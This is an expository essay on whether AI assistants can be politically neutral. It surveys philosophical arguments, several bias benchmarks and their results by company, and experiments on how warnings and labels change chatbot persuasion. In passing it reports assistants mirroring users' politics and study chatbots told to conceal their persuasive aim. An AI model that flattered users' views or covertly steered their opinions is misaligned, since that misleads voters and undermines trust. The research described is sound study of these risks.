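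Examples are harder to classify than tone. If every example the landlord sees is about repair costs, she gets a slanted answer made of relevant facts, and the Princeton audit suggests that ChatGPT's mirroring works through this kind of emphasis. But an assistant that ignored her situation would be less useful, and one that gave everyone the same answer couldn't help people who want to vote by their own values. A user who asks which candidate fits her views knows that the answer depends on them, whereas someone who asks what tariffs have done to the economy doesn't expect her party to affect the answer.

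A company can't easily fix this by giving its assistant a firm political character. When Fu and colleagues assigned political personas to five models, the personas changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far users could shift them. A simpler approach is to start with the same answer for everyone. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Sarah Cen, who studied chatbots' answers during the 2024 election, suggested beginning with "a fairly generic answer" and letting the conversation shape it. Users would then choose what the answer should adapt to and could see what had changed, but this would take them more time.

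## How neutral an assistant can be, and by what measure

An assistant that gave all users the same starting answer would treat them equally, but the answer could still favour one side. OpenAI and Anthropic promise more than equal treatment of users, and since July 2025 the White House has required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Whether an assistant can be neutral in this sense depends on what neutrality means and how it is measured.

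### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Most of their reasons come from an older debate among philosophers about whether a state can be neutral.

The political centre is itself a position. On rent control, a moderate might cap rent increases at inflation plus 2%, and both a tenants' union and a landlords' association might oppose that. So an assistant that finds the midpoint between the parties and defends it isn't neutral, though one that describes what the union and the landlords want without endorsing either still could be. But its choice of views to describe can affect how moderate each one sounds. The cap sounds like a compromise if an answer sets out a rent freeze and no controls at all, but like one of the extremes if the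 answer sets out only the cap and no controls.

Neutrality also rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject. But a football referee can be neutral between two teams without being neutral about the rules. Similarly, an assistant can be neutral between people who agree that both sides deserve a hearing, but not between them and someone who thinks only their own side does.

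Fisher and colleagues add that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Suppose voters see six advertisements against a ballot measure and two in favour. If an assistant refuses to discuss the measure, the ratio stays at 3 to 1. If it gives each voter two arguments for each side, the totals become eight messages against and four in favour, or 2 to 1. Compared with answering, then, refusing helps the richer campaign. But compared with having no assistant, refusing helps neither campaign, and answering helps the poorer one. Whether doing nothing is biased therefore depends on the baseline, and the two campaigns would choose different baselines.

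John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. Neutrality of aim, he wrote, means that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a person's whole outlook on what is right and good. He thought neutrality of effect was unachievable, because any set of laws will help some ways of life to spread and others to die out.

An assistant, too, can argue both sides of a ballot measure equally well and still move votes, if one side's arguments are better or less familiar. Stray and colleagues point out that an assistant with no effect on anyone's politics would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. Neutral effects are therefore a bad goal as well as an impossible one. Neutral intent is a better goal, but nobody can tell from an answer what the company intended. Fisher and colleagues conclude that even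 judging whether a system is neutral is often impossible, since its effects are uncertain and its makers' aims are hidden.

That conclusion leaves out how the assistant treats each side, which outsiders can observe without knowing what the company intended or how anyone voted.

There are also more ordinary technical obstacles to neutrality. Models learn from slanted text and from raters with political opinions. Their answers to the same question also vary, so a system that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a user who asks only once.

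Together, these steps show that no answer can be neutral in every sense and to everyone, but they leave open whether an assistant can be neutral in some particular respect. Fisher and colleagues don't think neutrality is a worthless goal. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". For example, an assistant that gives one side 300 words and the other 280 is closer to neutral than one that gives them 300 and 50.

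Raz's reply requires a scale of neutrality, though. Suppose one assistant gives both sides equal space but calls one side's plan a "scheme", while another uses plain words but gives one side less space. People can't say which is more neutral until they decide what to measure.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to all the systems in use. They assess each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over what information she gets. The last column lists the qualities they think each approximation lacks.

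| Applies to | Approximation | What it involves | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | Usefulness, user agency |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Clarity, user agency |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
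| One system | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | User agency |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's politics | Safety, fairness |
| One system | System transparency | Publishing the system's leanings and where they may come from | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many assistants with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

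Uniform neutrality has the fewest shortcomings, but it is a weak standard, since an assistant could meet it by giving everyone the same slanted answer. Avoidance can also give a cue by accident. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that schools currently get 30%, she may think it approves of that figure. Reasonable pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

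The researchers also checked which approximations of neutrality some 2024 and early 2025 models used. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers about universal human rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was better. An assistant can therefore be too neutral as well as not neutral enough, and deciding when it should answer directly is itself a political judgment. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o classified the answers, and people who checked a small sample agreed with it only 75% of the time.

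### Political questionnaires

The simplest test is to give a model a political quiz. *Large language models tend to express left-of-center political viewpoints* (Hedrih, 2024) describes an analysis of 24 chatbots, many of which gave left-of-centre answers. Models that had not been trained to act as assistants often showed no coherent pattern.

Quizzes force a choice that an assistant in ordinary use could avoid by explaining both sides. OpenAI objects that quizzes cover only a small part of everyday use. A model may also infer from the format that a researcher is asking and adjust its answers, as the previous section described.

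The scoring is a bigger problem. Stray and colleagues point out that nobody argues that the zero point of such a quiz is neutral. An assistant that gave the furthest-left answer to half the questions and the furthest-right answer to the other half would average zero and look like a perfect centrist, although every user who asked about a single issue would get an extreme view. An assistant that always sets out both sides in conversation could fail because it has to pick one side on the quiz.

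A single score can also miss biases unrelated to stated opinions. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models answer questionnaires and label the politics of news articles. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content, and they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.

### Paired requests

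Anthropic tests treatment directly. It sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, for example to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and to argue for the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Another model then grades the answers on three criteria:

- even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both answers
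- opposing perspectives, meaning whether an answer acknowledges the other side
- refusals

A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would do badly on the first criterion.

In November 2025, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, compared with 31% to 35% for Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

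The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Claude was partly grading its own responses. When Anthropic checked the results with other graders, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85% of the time. High agreement between models is only mildly reassuring, since they may make the same mistakes.

The graders also differed in what they counted as even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude failed such pairs. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so Llama 4's low score depends partly on a definition of even-handedness that reasonable people could dispute.

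Anthropic also acknowledges that the test concentrates on American politics, uses one short request at a time, and gives every topic the same weight whether or not voters care about it.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of the test in 16 languages. Eleven models wrote for and against positions on 14 topics, and an AI judge rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as uneven. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. The uneven pairs favoured the case for a position, such as support for environmental policies, 11.5 times as often as the case against it.

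However, the share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three judges. Choosing a different judge could therefore change a model's score by much more than the three points that separated the top four models in Anthropic's test.

Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model for neutral passages, and measured where these fell between the model's own cases for and against. This neutral point moved with the language of the request, which accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. An assistant could be midway between the two sides in English but lean towards one in Thai, and a user who reads only Thai would have no way to notice. Some of the language effect may come from the particular translations, since the researchers used only one for each language.

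The systematic part also made up only 12% of the variation. The other 88% came from differences between passages on the same topic, in the same language and from the same model, mostly because the requests were worded differently. A single answer is therefore very weak evidence that an assistant is biased.

A test of paired requests doesn't check accuracy, which Anthropic's rules for Claude also require. An assistant could pass by writing equally misleading essays for both sides, and an honest assistant could fail where the evidence is lopsided. If one user asked it to argue that fraud decided the 2020 American election and another asked it to argue that fraud didn't, it could give only the second user strong evidence.

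### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral question about the southern border, a user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative one, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

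GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without a good reason

Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard don't score a perfect zero. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models' scores were about 30% lower than their predecessors'. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones.

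OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher, though still fairly low. If half a percent of answers were political, as in the data on Claude, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of political answers were biased. If 3.9% were political, about a quarter of a percent of them would be biased.

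OpenAI treats an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, while Fisher and colleagues list refusal among the ways to approximate neutrality. An assistant that refused every political question would therefore fail OpenAI's standard while using a method on Fisher and colleagues' list. OpenAI's five forms of bias don't include inaccuracy, so an assistant could pass while calmly giving everyone the same false crime figures. It would lose points for saying which side of a debate it found stronger, even if it had first presented both sides carefully.

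### Slant in the eyes of readers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw it in seven companies' models.

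Partisans tend to see bias against their own side even in balanced coverage, so Republicans' complaints alone would be weak evidence that the answers lean left. The Democrats' ratings are the most telling because this tendency gave them no reason to call an answer left-leaning.

Readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's, which they rated the least slanted. xAI's models were the second most slanted, although the company advertises them as unbiased. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports an average slant of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where negative numbers indicate a lean towards the Democrats. People thought Gemini leaned left on six topics, right on three and neither way on 21, so some slants cancel out in its near-zero average.

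One of the questions was whether to keep the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba was that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, its answer included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that the states were divided. Readers saw less slant in neutral answers like this one and trusted them more.

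Hall accepts that the answers readers find neutral may not be the accurate ones. Readers could rate an assistant as neutral when it is vague about the cause of climate change, and as slanted when it says plainly that humans are warming the planet. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions that depend on values, so the ratings don't show how readers would judge an expert assistant on questions of fact. Hall also worries that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

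### Coverage of viewpoints

An answer can seem unslanted because it leaves almost everything out. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many of the public's viewpoints an answer represents. The title refers to the "Overton window", the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate.

Researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view on each question, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5. A model's score is the share of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over the questions.

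They found six viewpoints on whether to tighten gun laws or protect gun rights. Suppose an answer represents only the 61% who want stricter laws and the 5% with a particular mixed view. It covers two of the six viewpoints, so it scores 0.33. A second version of the score weights viewpoints by how many people hold them, which gives the same answer about 0.66. Leaving out a viewpoint that few people hold lowers the weighted score only slightly, but it lowers the unweighted score as much as leaving out a popular one.

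The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The score would be only 0.69 even if a viewpoint counted as covered when any one of the eight models represented it. On the weighted score, every model except DeepSeek V3 did worse than a hypothetical answer that represented only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this may partly be noise, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

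A long catalogue of opinions would score well on coverage, while a clear two-paragraph summary of the gun debate might cover only two viewpoints out of six. Stray and colleagues object that adding viewpoints always raises the score, even if the answer becomes harder to read or one group likes it less because of what it says about another. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed her own.

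### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues borrow from conflict mediation the idea that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, so they define a neutral answer by how much the two sides approve of it. They look for the answer with "maximum equal approval" in two steps. First, they discard any answer if another has more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Then they choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

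Here is an invented example, with approval on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Side A | Side B | Gap | Does another answer beat it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argues for A | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | No |
| Argues for B | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 | No |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | No |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | Yes, the balanced answer |

The first step eliminates the refusal because both sides prefer the balanced answer, side A by 0.70 to 0.40 and side B by 0.68 to 0.40. Of the three remaining answers, the balanced one has by far the smallest gap between the two sides. The refusal would rank first only if equality were all that mattered, since both sides dislike it equally.

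The result depends on which answers researchers test. If the table left out the balanced answer, no answer would beat the refusal, because the answer for A does worse than the refusal with side B, and the answer for B does worse with side A. The refusal would then count as the most neutral answer available. In theory, this problem goes away if there are endless small variations between the answer for A and the answer for B, because the frontier then has no gaps and crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point. In practice, researchers can test only a handful of answers.

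### The PARETO study

PARETO tried this definition on 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, the researchers sorted people into two sides by their answers to one survey question that captures the main disagreement, such as whether abortion should be legal. This avoids assuming that every dispute divides people into left and right. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty, for instance, had little to do with the general liberal–conservative divide.

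The researchers took ten real Reddit posts on each issue, two at each of five levels from strongly for to strongly against. Each of the 200 posts got eight answers. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs.

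The 7,434 participants each read one answer on each of four issues and rated it in seven ways. That made 208,152 ratings. The five questions about the answer itself, including whether people approved of it and whether it was fair, gave much the same results, so the researchers mostly report approval:

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
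| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. People who disagree about a policy can therefore often agree on what a good answer looks like, though agreement was harder to reach on abortion and healthcare than on most issues. The balanced answer was the best candidate for a neutral answer on 12 of the 20 issues, and partisans approved of it only a little less than an answer written for their own side.

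Grok's default resembles the refusal in the invented example. Its average approval was almost identical among liberals and conservatives, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer did better with one side and no worse with the other. The averages were close partly because slants in opposite directions offset each other. Liberals approved more of its answers on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives approved more of its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

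All the models did worse when the post was angry or loaded, which matches OpenAI's finding about charged questions. The written comments help explain some low ratings. One participant thought Claude was biased because it called the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". Others found it dehumanizing when an answer applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral question.

The comparison somewhat favours the balanced answer, because the researchers told GPT exactly how to write it and gave almost no instructions for the default answers. Claude or Gemini might have done as well with the same instructions. The study is therefore better evidence about the format than about which company makes the most neutral assistant.

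### One assistant, several verdicts

Three companies' models appear in three of these tests with quite different results:

| Company | Even-handed pairs (Anthropic, 2025) | Slant seen by readers (2025) | Liberal side's extra approval (PARETO, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 89% | Strongest, to the left | 0.12 |
| Google | 97% | Not clearly different from neutral | 0.07 |
| xAI | 96% | Second strongest, to the left | 0.01 |

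Google's models ranked highest on the first two measures, but liberals approved of Gemini's answers noticeably more than conservatives did. xAI's models came close to the top on the first measure and second from bottom on the second. Some of the inconsistency arises because the tests used different versions of each model, and the political slant of Grok's answers has changed between releases.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using the seven models and 15 questions that their study shares with the slant ratings. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. But they plausibly suggest that an answer stating several views firmly gives readers more to object to than a bland answer that represents few people.

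A company that reports a single neutrality score has therefore told users little, particularly if it designed the test. The company would inform them better by publishing results on several measures and in several languages, along with the graders' disagreements.

### What approval leaves out

An answer can win approval from both sides and still be false. Suppose both sides of a budget debate believe that foreign aid takes a quarter of federal spending. An answer that repeats the figure might get 0.70 from each side, and one that corrects it might get 0.62. Maximum equal approval would select the false answer. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers towards accuracy. That seems likely when one side would spot the error, but it doesn't help when both sides believe it. PARETO can't show whether approval favours accurate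 answers, because the researchers deliberately chose disputes about values.

An average can also hide the views of small groups. If a group makes up 2% of one side, and all its members switch from complete approval of an answer to complete disapproval, that side's score falls by only 0.02, the same as the gap in the invented example. Stray and colleagues reply that their measure protects minorities because it gives both sides equal weight whatever their size. If 20% of people are on one side, each of them counts for four times as much as a person on the other. But this protects a minority only if it makes up a whole side.

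They suggest that if an answer has room for *k* sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population should have one. In an answer with two sides, a group needs half the population to be sure of a place. A group of 2% would be sure of one only in an answer with 50 sides, which would be too long for people to read. People the survey doesn't reach, such as foreigners affected by a trade policy or tenants who have yet to move to a city, don't count.

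Equal approval may also favour the side that already has more power. Critics such as the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argue that treating unequal groups identically preserves the inequality. Stray and colleagues answer that people often dispute which side has more power, so equal approval is the safest starting point, though they accept that giving one side's approval more weight may sometimes be right.

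Finally, a side can gain by becoming harder to please. Suppose side B in the invented example starts to resent any mention of A's arguments, so its approval of the balanced answer drops from 0.68 to 0.50. If a new answer that leans towards B gets 0.60 from both sides, that answer now has maximum equal approval. Side A has lost space in the answer only because its opponents became less tolerant. A company that trained an assistant on approval would need to watch for this, for example by using paired requests to check that the assistant still argued A's case as well as it argued B's.

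## Whether an assistant persuades more when it seems neutral

If people on both sides approve of an assistant's answers, they may also start to believe them. Research on cues gives some reason to expect this. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a listener follows a source she thinks is knowledgeable and probably on her side. An assistant that seems neutral could meet that condition for people of every party.

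A conservative may still trust a conservative assistant more than a neutral one, so the neutral assistant's advantage would be that it can persuade people on both sides. In the earlier worked example, a source that doesn't share the voter's interests is merely uninformative, so an endorsement raises her confidence by 30 points multiplied by the chance that the source shares her interests. Suppose conservatives put that chance at 90% for a conservative assistant, and liberals put it at 30%. Its endorsements would move conservatives 27 points and liberals 9, or 18 on average in an evenly divided electorate. If everyone put the chance at 70% for a neutral assistant, its endorsements would move everyone 21 points.

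### Warning people that ChatGPT opposes their party

DiGiuseppe and Robison approached this prediction from the other end, by making an assistant look less neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes how they first asked Americans to choose between pairs of statements on six economic questions. One statement in each pair was a misconception by the standards of most academic economists:

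- governments should balance their budgets as households do
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing
- each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen
- trade deficits make a country poorer
- tax cuts pay for themselves
- buying American-made products makes the country richer

Of the initial 2,414 respondents, 93% held at least one of these beliefs. The 2,144 people in the final sample each discussed one of their misconceptions with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The model had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

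Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it, and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". In the third group, Republicans read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read a warning that it leaned right.

The last group read a similar warning that included facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

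| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI can be biased, no direction given | About 1.17 | None detectable |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts and a photograph of Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% intervals for the last two figures, 9% to 35% and 16% to 40%, overlap, so Altman's politics may have added nothing. Among people who had firmly believed their misconception, 34.4% abandoned it entirely after a conversation with no warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning.

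Still, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained after that warning. In the worked example, a fall in trust from 70% to 50% would cut the effect of an endorsement from 21 points to 15, or by 29%, which is close to what happened. But that calculation assumes that an untrustworthy source is uninformative. If people had instead treated an untrustworthy chatbot as an opponent, its endorsement would have had no effect at 50% trust. Respondents seem either to have considered the chatbot less reliable or to have judged its arguments partly on their merits, a possibility the example leaves out.

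The transcripts somewhat support the second explanation. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another model compare pairs of conversations and judge which respondent was more argumentative and which more dismissive. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. Someone who argues gives the chatbot an objection to answer, which may be why it still changed so many minds.

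The effect didn't clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans. It appeared on only four of the six topics, though the groups for each topic were too small to show much.

Warning people that a chatbot is biased seems to reduce its persuasiveness more than telling them that their party's leader disagrees, which made little difference in the experiment by Tappin and colleagues. The warning gives people a reason to doubt the argument itself, while the leader's disagreement is only a second opinion.

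### Labels that only name the author

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount a message labelled as AI-generated. In 2024, they had 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They used GPT-4o to write all the messages and then corrected the factual errors. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

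The messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The effects of messages with the AI label and messages with no label differed by 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Most people believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference. The word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI. The researchers also chose policies that few people had strong feelings about.

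*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that readers thought a news article was less accurate when it had an AI label, but supported the policy it described just as much. Health messages may be different. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

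Labeling a chatbot as AI is mostly redundant once someone is talking to it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice just before the rule took effect, by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those shown no label remembered seeing one.

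A reader learns from an authorship label what wrote the message, but gets little idea of whose side the writer is on. Some readers may think that AI knows more than a person and others that it knows less, and these reactions could cancel out. A claim that the AI favours the other party, however, bears directly on whether it shares the reader's interests, which is what Lupia and McCubbins's listener needs to know.

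A label can also show the AI's own verdict. For *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Others saw media bias ratings from the service Ground News, either as published or with left and right reversed.

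People's ratings of headlines followed ChatGPT's verdicts on accuracy. When ChatGPT called a headline inaccurate, liberals lowered their ratings the most and conservatives lowered theirs less. ChatGPT's influence still varied less across political groups than that of Ground News, whose bias ratings did little to persuade conservatives. Hoq and colleagues take this as a sign that people see ChatGPT as more neutral. But Ground News rated bias while ChatGPT judged accuracy, so the comparison can't show that ChatGPT's reputation caused the difference.

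### Warnings about motive

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the chatbot's actual instructions, including which policy it would argue for, how it would try to persuade them, and that it had to hide this aim. The average shift fell to 6.3 points, half the shift without any notice. Like the Americans whom DiGiuseppe and Robison had warned, these people argued back more. They also wanted tougher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Everyone in the experiment already knew that a campaign for the policy had sent the chatbot, so learning about the concealment may have mattered as much as learning about the aim, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the two effects.

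A much vaguer warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a lesson of only a few sentences. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Both models argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle.

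Across the two experiments, the lesson cut persuasion by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%). That figure averages the percentage reduction on each topic. In points, the average reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.42 without a warning. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the topics differently, but it suggests that 48% may overstate the effect. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, which made no measurable difference.

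This lesson worked and the general warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment didn't, even though neither named a side. The wording may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning described bias as a flaw that developers try to fix, which is a reason to doubt the assistant's competence, whereas Orchinik and Rand told people that a model can have motives, which is a reason to question whose interests it serves. The topics also differed. Economists largely agree about the six misconceptions, while there are reasonable arguments on both sides of the death penalty. Nobody has tested the two warnings in one experiment.

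Warnings about bias have failed when the AI didn't present an argument for people to answer. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reprints the summary of two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. Unlike a chatbot's claim, which a person can dispute, an accepted suggestion becomes part of the writer's own essay. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' opinions moved towards it. Telling them about the bias before or after the task didn't help. According to The Transmitter, most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

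### What a warning costs

The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was meant to correct mistakes and was instructed to be truthful, so warnings that would have protected people from a slanted assistant left them more misinformed about economics. The strongest warning also slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally and made them less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

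If nine in ten political conversations move users ten points closer to the truth and one moves them ten points further away, the average gain is eight points. A warning that halves all persuasion cuts that gain to four points. If both kinds of conversation have equally large effects, warning everyone helps only when misleading conversations outnumber accurate ones. Someone who thinks a manipulated vote does far more harm than a corrected belief does good would support the warning at a lower share of misleading conversations.

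Users need a warning that makes them more discerning. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they didn't test their lesson on a chatbot that was telling the truth.

A longer lesson on how language models are trained may make people harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had Americans play the part of a language model in training, by predicting words and choosing the answers that raters would reward. Others watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without a good cause, or recommended hotels. The lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Among people who gave money, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity than the others ($72 against $63) and less to the dubious request ($43 against $61). But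 these groups were small, and fewer people gave to the charity at all after the lesson.

Another approach is to warn people only when an assistant has been instructed to persuade. Ordinary answers would then keep their credibility, but an assistant told to talk people out of conspiracy theories would need the same notice as a campaign's chatbot. The notice might not make it much less persuasive, since Costello and colleagues found no clear loss of effect when believers knew that the model would try to change their minds. But their experiment was too small to reliably detect even a halving of the effect.

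Accusations of bias are also easy to make. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans and Democrats read opposite accounts of the same model's bias, and persuasion fell in both parties. If an assistant keeps correcting a politician's claims, the politician could therefore weaken the corrections by calling the assistant biased, without showing that any of its answers were wrong.

### Testing neutrality itself

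None of these experiments shows that a neutral assistant persuades more than a slanted one. In the experiments on warnings, researchers changed what people believed about a chatbot and left its instructions alone. In their stealth experiment, Velez and colleagues changed the instructions instead. The stealth arguments moved users by 0.060 standard deviations if they had trusted the chatbot before the experiment and by 0.021 if they hadn't. The theory of cues predicts a difference in this direction, but this one could easily be chance.

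A proper test would vary both the assistant's actual slant and what people are told about it. Some people would talk to an assistant that gives balanced answers and others to one that favours a side, and researchers would confirm the difference with paired requests and readers' ratings. Within each group, researchers would tell some people that the assistant is neutral, some that it favours the other party, some that it favours their own, and some nothing. The most worrying combination is a slanted assistant that people are told is neutral. If it changed people's views more than the same assistant with no description, a company would gain influence by falsely advertising its assistant as neutral.

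DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings may have reduced persuasion by putting people in a partisan mood, whichever side the chatbot was on. The group who heard that the assistant favours their own party would help test this. If that warning reduced persuasion just as much, the chatbot's side would not matter.

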